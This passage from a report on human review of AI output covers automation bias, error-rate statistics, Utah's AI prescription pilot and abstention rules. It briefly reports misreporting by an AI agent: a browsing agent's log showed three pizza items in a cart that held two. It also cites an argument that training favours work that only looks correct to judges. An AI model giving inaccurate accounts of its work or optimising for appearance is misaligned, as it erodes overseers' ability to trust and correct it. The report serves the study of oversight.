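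Some of the misses come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who answer "absent" again and again may start to do so too quickly. They can catch some of these slips when an experiment lets them correct their last response. Someone who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could develop the same habit, so an undo button is an easy precaution.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

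*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. But experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching for something that hardly ever happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, reviewers who must tick a box for each AI output can do so without noticing what the output says.

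Automation also makes people lose the skill that supervision requires. An operator who no longer runs the process by hand gets out of practice, and later operators may never learn the skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. Similarly, a clerk who has spent two years approving a model's invoices could become worse at recognising a wrong one.

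Plant operators watch a process continuously and may have only seconds to react, while someone reviewing documents can take breaks and look things up. The half-hour limit may therefore not apply to people reading contracts, but they could still lose their skills as operators do.

### Fluent wrong answers

Unlike a hidden weapon that a baggage screener has to find, a language model's wrong answer often comes with reasons and sources that make it look right.

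*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore the recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the scores there by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

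Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered on their own, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

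In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer before seeing a wrong one from the model. In 17 of these, or 35 percent, the physician gave up the right answer. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where physicians thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source.

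The study's figures also imply that the model alone correctly answered about 87.5 percent of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. The physicians using the model answered 82.6 percent correctly, on a slightly different set of questions. Although the physicians did better with the model's help, their review may have lowered the accuracy of its answers.

Confident wording has a similar effect to sources. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65 percent of answers worded with certainty. The study combined this rate with how often each model was confidently wrong, and estimated that the risk of someone relying on a wrong answer was nearly 10 percent for GPT-4o and 40 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are old, and newer ones may express certainty differently.

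Training may make the remaining errors harder to notice. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people can give high ratings to work whose mistakes they overlook. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such training favours work that looks correct to human judges, and that models also make mistakes unlike those people are used to finding. This is an argument about AI-written research, not a measurement of how many errors people catch, but it gives a reason to expect them to catch fewer even if rarity has no effect on how they read.

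Error rates in these medical studies were much higher than 1 percent. Half of the cases in the trial's second group contained an error, as did about one in eight of the model's answers in the dermatology study. Neither study measured how physicians would perform after seeing 99 correct answers in a row.

### Where review works well

Reviewers can also remove most of the errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That is a catch rate of about 88 percent, though omissions were harder to find. The errors were common, so reviewers had reason to expect them, and a clinician who has just seen the patient knows roughly what the note should contain.

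*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists used an AI system that interprets images of lung tissue. Their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's result in only 0.6 percent of observations, and they adopted a harmful wrong answer in 0.2 percent. Because these are shares of all observations, they would be low for any accurate system, and they don't show what share of the system's errors the pathologists caught. The system is also not a language model.

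### The effort of checking

Checking work that one did not write takes effort, which researchers call the verification burden. Whoever wrote a report knows where each figure came from, but a reviewer has to find out. This is easy for some outputs, such as a sum that a program can repeat, but for others, as in the clerk's example, the reviewer has to redo most of the job.

*For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written draft. At that speed, editing a million medical notes would take 75,000 hours, nine times as long as at 30 seconds each. Editing a draft would save a quarter of the time on a note that takes six minutes to write, but would take half a minute longer than writing a four-minute note from scratch.

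*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In hospital pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. An organisation should therefore time the work instead of asking reviewers whether the model helps.

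Checking can make the process worse. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse when they received a computer's advice, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Whether checking cancels the time saved depends on how much quicker an output is to check than to produce, and the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

### Review of AI-written code

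Software is the best current test, because models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure is not an error rate, since an engineer may also step in to ask for a different feature.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites MAP, a study of 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields. MAP found that 68 percent of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74 percent depend mainly on people to evaluate the results.

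Code should be easier to review than most text, because reviewers can run it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew Python. Each used a coding agent for six tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke a written requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

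The participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks and handed in faulty code in the other 43 (61 percent). In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

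By contrast, participants readily recognised faults that made the check fail. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" applies well to coding agents. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, and over the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

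After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the participants how their code had performed. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second, although practice could explain part of the rise. Their average confidence barely changed.

These were laboratory tasks, and professional engineers reviewing code they know well could do better. But two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so the participants had more reason to suspect one than someone reviewing the work of a 99 percent reliable agent. The experiment also doesn't measure how many more defects reach users when a company cuts back on code review. To find out, a company would have to release similar changes with and without review and compare the defects that later appear in use.

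Another reason agents that use a web browser are hard to check is that the reviewer often sees only the agent's account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company work with such an agent. One participant asked it to order a pizza and believed its log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two. On a task about the price of aquarium passes, the participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts.

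### Ways to raise the catch rate

People miss errors partly because they expect none, so an organisation can plant known errors among the outputs and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they found. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take further training.

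In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In an experiment with 32 students, planting extra targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, without a significant increase in false alarms. But when students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Mistakes planted in AI output therefore have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what a model's next serious mistake will look like.

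Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

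A second reviewer could help with text as well. If two people each missed 30 percent of the errors independently, they would both miss 9 percent, or 900 of 10,000. But people tend to miss the same difficult errors, and the reading would take about 16,700 hours. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces the effect of rarity.

A rough calculation suggests that planting errors could be worth the extra reading time. To make one in ten outputs faulty, an organisation would have to add about 100,000 faulty outputs to its million, which would take reviewers another 833 hours to read. If the miss rate then fell from 30 to 16 percent, as in Wolfe's experiment, reviewers would catch 1,400 more real errors. That is about 36 minutes of extra reading for each one, half the time they already spend per error found. This estimate is optimistic, because the improvement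 in Becker's experiment was smaller, and the organisation would also have to make sure that no planted error ever went out.

Even a few planted errors help to estimate d. If reviewers find 140 of 200 planted errors and 7,000 real ones, their catch rate is about 70 percent and they have missed about 3,000 real errors. The estimated catch rate will be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted error straight after the reviewer's decision should reduce that loss of trust.

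Showing sources is a less dependable remedy. Sources helped the physicians in Chanda's study accept right answers, but also led them to accept wrong ones that seemed well supported. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several ways of displaying an agent's work. People found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, partly because they accepted a wrong answer if the process looked reasonable. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, 12 participants found errors faster but were not noticeably more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one.

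It may be better to have people do some of the work before they see the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. When people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer, the researchers found no such difference between questions the model got right and those it got wrong, but accuracy was close to that of people working alone.

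Prompts to think critically can also have unexpected effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people reviewing AI-written plans. People asked to examine a plan's assumptions missed errors least often, while those asked to consider what-if questions missed them most often. But the group that examined assumptions also had the lowest overall accuracy after statistical adjustment, so the benefit of that prompt is doubtful.

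Directing attention to doubtful outputs has stronger support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two cues. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a reviewer less careful, which is a real danger when different models make the same mistakes.

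The amount of review needed also depends on how easy it is to identify the doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review for 39.2 percent of its work and the other for 29.6 percent.

An organisation can also review a random sample more carefully instead of reading everything. The 8,300 hours needed to skim a million outputs would be enough to spend ten minutes on each of 50,000. At a 1 percent error rate, that sample would contain about 500 errors, and some 9,500 others would be used without review. Sampling is a poor way to remove errors, but the extra time per output gives reviewers a much better chance of measuring how many there are.

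## How to show that an error rate is low enough

Before an organisation stops reviewing a model's output, it needs evidence that the model's error rate is below the break-even rate. The usual method is to run the model on a random sample of cases, have people grade the outputs carefully and count the errors. A sample gives only a range of plausible error rates, and people must grade many outputs to show that the rate is very low.

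### The rule of three

Suppose a tester grades n outputs and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a model with error rate p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of making no errors in n independent trials. By convention, the tester rules out any rate that would produce no errors less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The 95 percent upper confidence limit is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

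In testing, 300 trials without an error support an error rate below 1 percent, and 30,000 support one below 0.01 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes ten times as many trials to show, because the tester needs that many more to have the same chance of seeing an error.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Grading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
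| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

In the clerk's example, unchecked use beats working by hand when the error rate is below 0.6 percent. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 500 trials without an error, which cost $1,750 at $3.50 each. If the true error rate is 0.1 percent, the savings from unchecked use cover that sum after 700 items. For a job that needs 99.999 percent reliability, one person would have to grade trials for about 14 years.

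When the sample does contain errors, the range of plausible error rates is wider than many people expect. Five errors in 500 trials, an observed rate of 1 percent, are compatible with any true rate from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. In the clerk's example, unchecked use gains $1.50 an item at the lower rate and loses $8.50 at the higher one, so the test doesn't show whether the clerk should stop checking. Precision depends mainly on how many errors the tester finds. At a rate of 1 percent, the sample of 50,000 outputs described at the end of the last section would contain about 500 errors, which would narrow the range to between 0.91 and 1.09 percent.

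These limits hold only if the graders notice every error. If they catch only 70 percent, 300 trials with no detected errors support a limit of 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent, and the tester needs about 430 such trials to support 1 percent. The trials must also be independent. Asking a model the same 50 questions six times yields 300 answers, but since models tend to repeat their mistakes on a given question, those answers may provide little more evidence than 50 trials.

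### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying out a staged removal of review for prescription renewals. The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the health company Doctronic signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI system can renew common prescriptions that a clinician has already written, but not those for controlled substances. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in their health, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The agreement reduces review in three phases:

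- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the office has to approve the move. This is an improvement because a mixed sample of 250 would include only about five prescriptions for blood thinners if they made up 2 percent of renewals.

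At the time of the latest reports, physicians were still reviewing every refill. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) said this in April 2026, after the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the partnership, also put the pilot in its first phase. The agreement's initial term ran to October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision. The state's FAQ lists neither an extension nor a drug group that has reached the second phase.

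Finding no errors in 250 renewals would support only an error rate below about 1.2 percent. At that limit, a million renewals would contain 12,000 mistakes. If the next 1,000 renewals, which make up the second phase, also had no errors, the limit would fall to 0.24 percent. The signed agreement requires doctors to review all the cases in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check on 10 percent of them. That would be only 100 cases, and finding no errors in 100 cases would support only a rate below 3 percent.

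Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence a little, because many patients come back for a second or third prescription. If the system makes a mistake about a patient's medical history, it may get all of that patient's prescriptions wrong.

In the first five months of the first phase, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the system recommended. In the remaining cases, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Only disagreements got a second review, so this procedure could raise the 91 percent but not lower it, even though a second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved.

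Not every disagreement is an error by the system. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That makes the 9 percent less worrying. But if doctors often disagree among themselves, even a flawless system would fall short of 99 percent agreement, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a system that makes one real mistake in every 50 cases.

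About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk from the disagreements as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. However, a doctor had authorised every renewal, so the absence of incidents is much weaker evidence about how the system would perform without review than with it.

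The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use across real patient populations. It also noted that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. A reviewer who sees only the information the system collected may miss the same warning signs as the system, and the two will then agree.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set numerical thresholds for a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication. Doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows up to four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6 percent. A system with a true rate of 3 percent would pass about one time in eight. The second allows up to nine in 1,000, which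 lowers the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

The state's newer pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few minor conditions, have a separate rule for the gravest errors. The system has to agree with doctors in 95 percent of cases, and it may not miss a single "hard stop" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the system to block the case or hand it over. The separate rule is useful because a system could reach 95 percent agreement and still make dangerous errors. But if only 15 of 300 patients have a hard stop, catching all 15 is evidence only that the miss rate is below 18 percent. To show that the system misses fewer than 1 percent of hard stops, testers would need about 300 cases that contain one, and they would probably have to construct most of them.

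### Wrong reference answers

Testers usually grade an output by comparing it with a reference answer, and some reference answers are wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or missing information. One question began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

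On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions before the cleaning and 4.3 errors on 273 questions after it. The measured error rate fell from 6.3 to 1.6 percent without any change to the models. Faults in the benchmark caused 77 percent of the recorded errors on SVAMP and 48 percent on GSM8K, a set of harder school problems. Such faults caused more than half of the errors on 8 of the 14 benchmarks where the team could make the comparison, but very few on benchmarks generated by a program.

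Mistakes in the reference answers matter more as the model gets better. Suppose 1 percent of the reference answers are wrong. A model with a true error rate of 10 percent will seem to have a rate of about 11 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. A model with a true error rate of 0.1 percent will seem to have a rate of about 1.1 percent, and ten out of eleven of its recorded errors will be due to wrong reference answers.

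An organisation can have experts recheck every apparent error, which at these rates means only 11 outputs in 1,000. It should also recheck some of the apparent successes. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses faulty questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the models' mistakes are counted as successes, and the models look more reliable than they are.

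Even a perfect score on a clean benchmark may prove little about a model's error rate. Vendrow and colleagues count a benchmark as passed when a model answers every question correctly. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 did so on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions, which supports an error rate below 1.1 percent. The smallest cleaned set has 100 questions, so a perfect score on it supports only a rate below 3 percent.

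### Test cases and real work

A confidence limit accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. It assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the real ones, and as the Whisper results showed, a different mix can change an error rate greatly.

In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2 percent of the time, with no hallucinations. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 consultations supports a hallucination rate below 0.6 percent for similar consultations. Renewing a prescription may well be easier, but it includes steps that the study didn't test, such as reading the drug and dose from a photograph of a pill bottle.

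It is safer to draw test cases at random from the work the model will do. For a few weeks, an organisation can give the model the same cases as its staff, act only on the staff's work, and compare the results. Such a test can miss seasonal work, like the tax forms that arrive every April.

### Updates and repeated attempts

When the model changes, the count of error-free trials starts again. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers record every change, even to a prompt, and retest whatever it affects. An organisation that processes 1,000 items a day needs a month of full review to collect 30,000 trials, so it will never finish if its supplier updates the model every month.

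Small adjustments count as changes too. Doctors in the Utah pilot thought that 31 percent of the system's referrals to them were overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could make it more useful, but the 91 percent agreement rate wouldn't apply to the additional approvals, because they would be cases that the old version had referred to doctors.

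Repeated testing also makes it easier to pass by luck. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a developer makes a trivial change after each failed test and tries again, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40 percent. A developer that reports an error-free run should also report how many runs came before it.

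Keeping the same model version for longer reduces the grading work, as long as the supplier still offers that version. For outputs such as product tags or payment amounts, an organisation can also run the old and new versions on the same cases and grade only those where the results differ. If 2 percent of 30,000 results differ, people have to grade 600. This works only when the old version's results are already known to be good, and it helps little with free text, where nearly every output differs in wording.

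### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers reached the limits of testing long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work began with requirements for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years, and any correction to the software would restart the test.

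Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish such rates for software. They considered reliability growth models as a possible way around the problem. These models forecast the failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but they found that the models still need far too much testing.

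Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version's failure doesn't matter if the others work. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion runs. But to confirm this directly, a tester would need about 30 billion runs without a joint failure, and the second version was supposed to make such a long test unnecessary. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a companion paper by Butler and Finelli, adds that arguments for independence are too weak to take it as given. The same objection applies to multiplying the error rates of two language models, which often make the same mistakes.

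*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also considers evidence from a system's design and from good engineering practice. It concludes that combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of extremely low failure rates.

Even a long run of error-free tests gives limited assurance about future outputs. If a tester starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after n clean trials, the chance that the next N are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). When N equals n, this is about one half, so after 250 flawless renewals, the chance that the next 250 are also flawless is only about 50 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the next million outputs contain no error, the tester would first need to see 19 million error-free outputs. A tester who is more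 confident than this must be relying on something besides the test results.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show in about two months that its injury rate is no higher, if no injuries occurred.

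Language models are often easier to test than cars or aircraft. A company can run 3 million test cases in parallel, and if a program can reliably check each answer, as with arithmetic, finding no errors supports a claim that the error rate is below one in a million. Most office work doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. The limits of testing matter mainly where people must grade the answers or where a single failure could be catastrophic. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

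### Random audits

An organisation can stop reviewing every output once it has enough evidence that the expected loss is acceptable, even without complete proof, and then keep grading a random sample.

The number of outputs checked matters far more than the percentage of outputs checked. Suppose a service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and doctors audit 5 percent of them, or 100. If they find no errors in a month, that supports an error rate below 3 percent. If they find none in a year, that supports a rate below 0.25 percent, provided the rate has stayed the same. A service with a million renewals a month could audit only 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, and a month without errors would support a rate below 0.3 percent.

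Audits are good at detecting large increases in the error rate. If the rate jumps to 5 percent, a sample of 100 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one error. If it rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent, so the increase could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. A dangerous mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals would probably occur two or three times a year, and the year's audits would have only an 11 percent chance of including one. For such mistakes, complaints and incident reports may be more informative than a random sample.

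An audit works only if the auditors choose cases at random, catch most of the errors and finish before too much harm has occurred. The organisation also has to decide in advance what result would make it resume review. In Utah's newer pilots, a severe adverse event or critical system failure stops the system from acting alone and returns every case to a doctor.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long tested samples to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. The inspector tests a fixed number of parts and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are bad. An organisation can treat a day's model output the same way, holding it back until someone has graded a sample.

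The simplest plan accepts a batch only if the sample contains no errors, but it rejects many good batches. The table compares it with a plan that uses a larger sample and allows a few errors. Both plans accept a batch with a 1 percent error rate about 5 percent of the time.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 300 outputs, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 1,050 outputs, up to 5 errors allowed |
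|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 0.25% | 47% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |

A model with an error rate of 0.25 percent, a quarter of the allowed limit, still fails the smaller test more than half the time. It passes the larger test 95 percent of the time, but that test requires grading three and a half times as many outputs. The choice depends on whether grading another 750 outputs costs more than wrongly sending a good batch back for full review.

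Acceptance sampling tests each batch separately, so the error rate doesn't have to stay the same from day to day. The method still assumes that the sample is random and the grading is accurate. The sample must also be as large as the target rate requires, however small the batch. An organisation that produces 500 outputs a day would have to check all of them to show that one day's error rate is below 0.01 percent.

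### Evidence from earlier versions

If a new version closely resembles an old one, a tester can use Bayesian statistics to count the old version's record as evidence. The tester decides how many clean trials that record is worth, say m, and adds them to the n clean trials of the new version. The upper limit on the error rate then becomes roughly 3/(m + n).

For example, a company may have 27,000 clean trials of the old version and decide that each is worth a tenth of a new trial. That gives m = 2,700, so 300 clean trials of the new version support an error rate below 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. But nine tenths of that evidence depends on a judgement that the versions are similar. If the update introduced a new kind of error, the old trials are irrelevant and the evidence only supports a limit of 1 percent. The company should calculate the result for several values of m, including zero,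 and see whether its decision changes.

### Forecasts from near-failures

A test usually records only whether each output was right. If the model answers two questions correctly, the results look the same even if it would never get the first wrong and would get the second wrong once in 100 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such differences in failure probability to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

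Jones and colleagues estimated each query's failure probability, which is the chance that it produces a particular bad output, either from the model's own probabilities for that output or by sampling many answers to the query. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme values, −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n. They fitted this line to the ten queries with the highest failure probabilities in a test and extended it to larger n.

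Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.01 percent of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 0.1 percent of the time. The line predicts failure rates of about 0.6 percent for the worst query in 10,000, 2 percent for the worst in 100,000 and 5 percent for the worst in a million. A test with one attempt at each of 1,000 queries would probably find no failures.

Most of the experiments used requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, sent to Claude models that are now old. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72 percent were that close, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, was typically wrong by a factor of about 250. It also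 underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method.

A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 50 can't show that an error rate is below 0.6 percent. It is more useful as a warning that a failure absent from the test is likely to appear in use. Forecasting can also require a lot of sampling. In one experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, which is practical only if a program can recognise the failure.

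The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test, and the experiments checked this only for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test. It also assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. Jones and colleagues note that this mix may change as attackers adapt their requests to the model and users find new uses for it. Ordinary errors can also break the assumption. If a model always misreads one unusual invoice layout and the test includes no such invoice, the test provides no near-failures from which to forecast the mistake.

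## Handing over doubtful cases and adding automatic checks

A model whose error rate is too high for it to run without human review may still be reliable enough on some of its cases. If an organisation can identify the doubtful cases, it can send those to people and use the other outputs without review. Passing on a case this way is called abstention, and the share of cases the system keeps is its coverage. The organisation can also add an automatic check that catches some errors before they take effect. Both methods can lower the error rate of unreviewed output without a better model.

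### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow, a pattern recognition researcher, worked out that a system should abstain and pass a case to a person when the estimated chance of error exceeds the penalty for handing the case over divided by the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for a choice between two labels. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for abstaining, the system should give a label only when that label's chance of being right is above 1 − c.

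In the clerk's example, an error that gets through costs $500 and doing a case by hand costs $5, so the clerk should get every case with more than a 1 percent chance of error. Deming's all-or-none rule doesn't apply, because some cases are now known to be riskier than others.

Suppose the model processes 10,000 cases and gets 1 percent, or 100, wrong. If the 2,000 least certain cases contain 80 of those errors, handing them to a clerk leaves 20 errors in the other 8,000, a rate of 0.25 percent. In the clerk's example, using all 10,000 outputs unchecked would cost the organisation $20,000 more than doing the work by hand. Handing over the 2,000 doubtful cases would make it $10,000 cheaper than working by hand, even though the organisation pays for both the model and the clerk on those cases.

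The 2,000 cases have an error rate of 4 percent. If people review the model's answers to them instead of starting from scratch, they will see an average of one error per 25 cases instead of one per 100, so they should miss a smaller share of the errors.

The burden of handing over a case can vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the problem that allows for this. The chance of error must be higher to justify handing over a case that takes an expert an hour than one that takes a minute.

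Good estimates of the chance of error are hard to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far from the true values. But an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent, a case goes to the clerk whether its estimated chance of error is 2 percent or 40 percent.

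### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match accuracy, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers with a score of 90 percent are right. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues count both calibration and discrimination as parts of predictability, and Pan and colleagues note that a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

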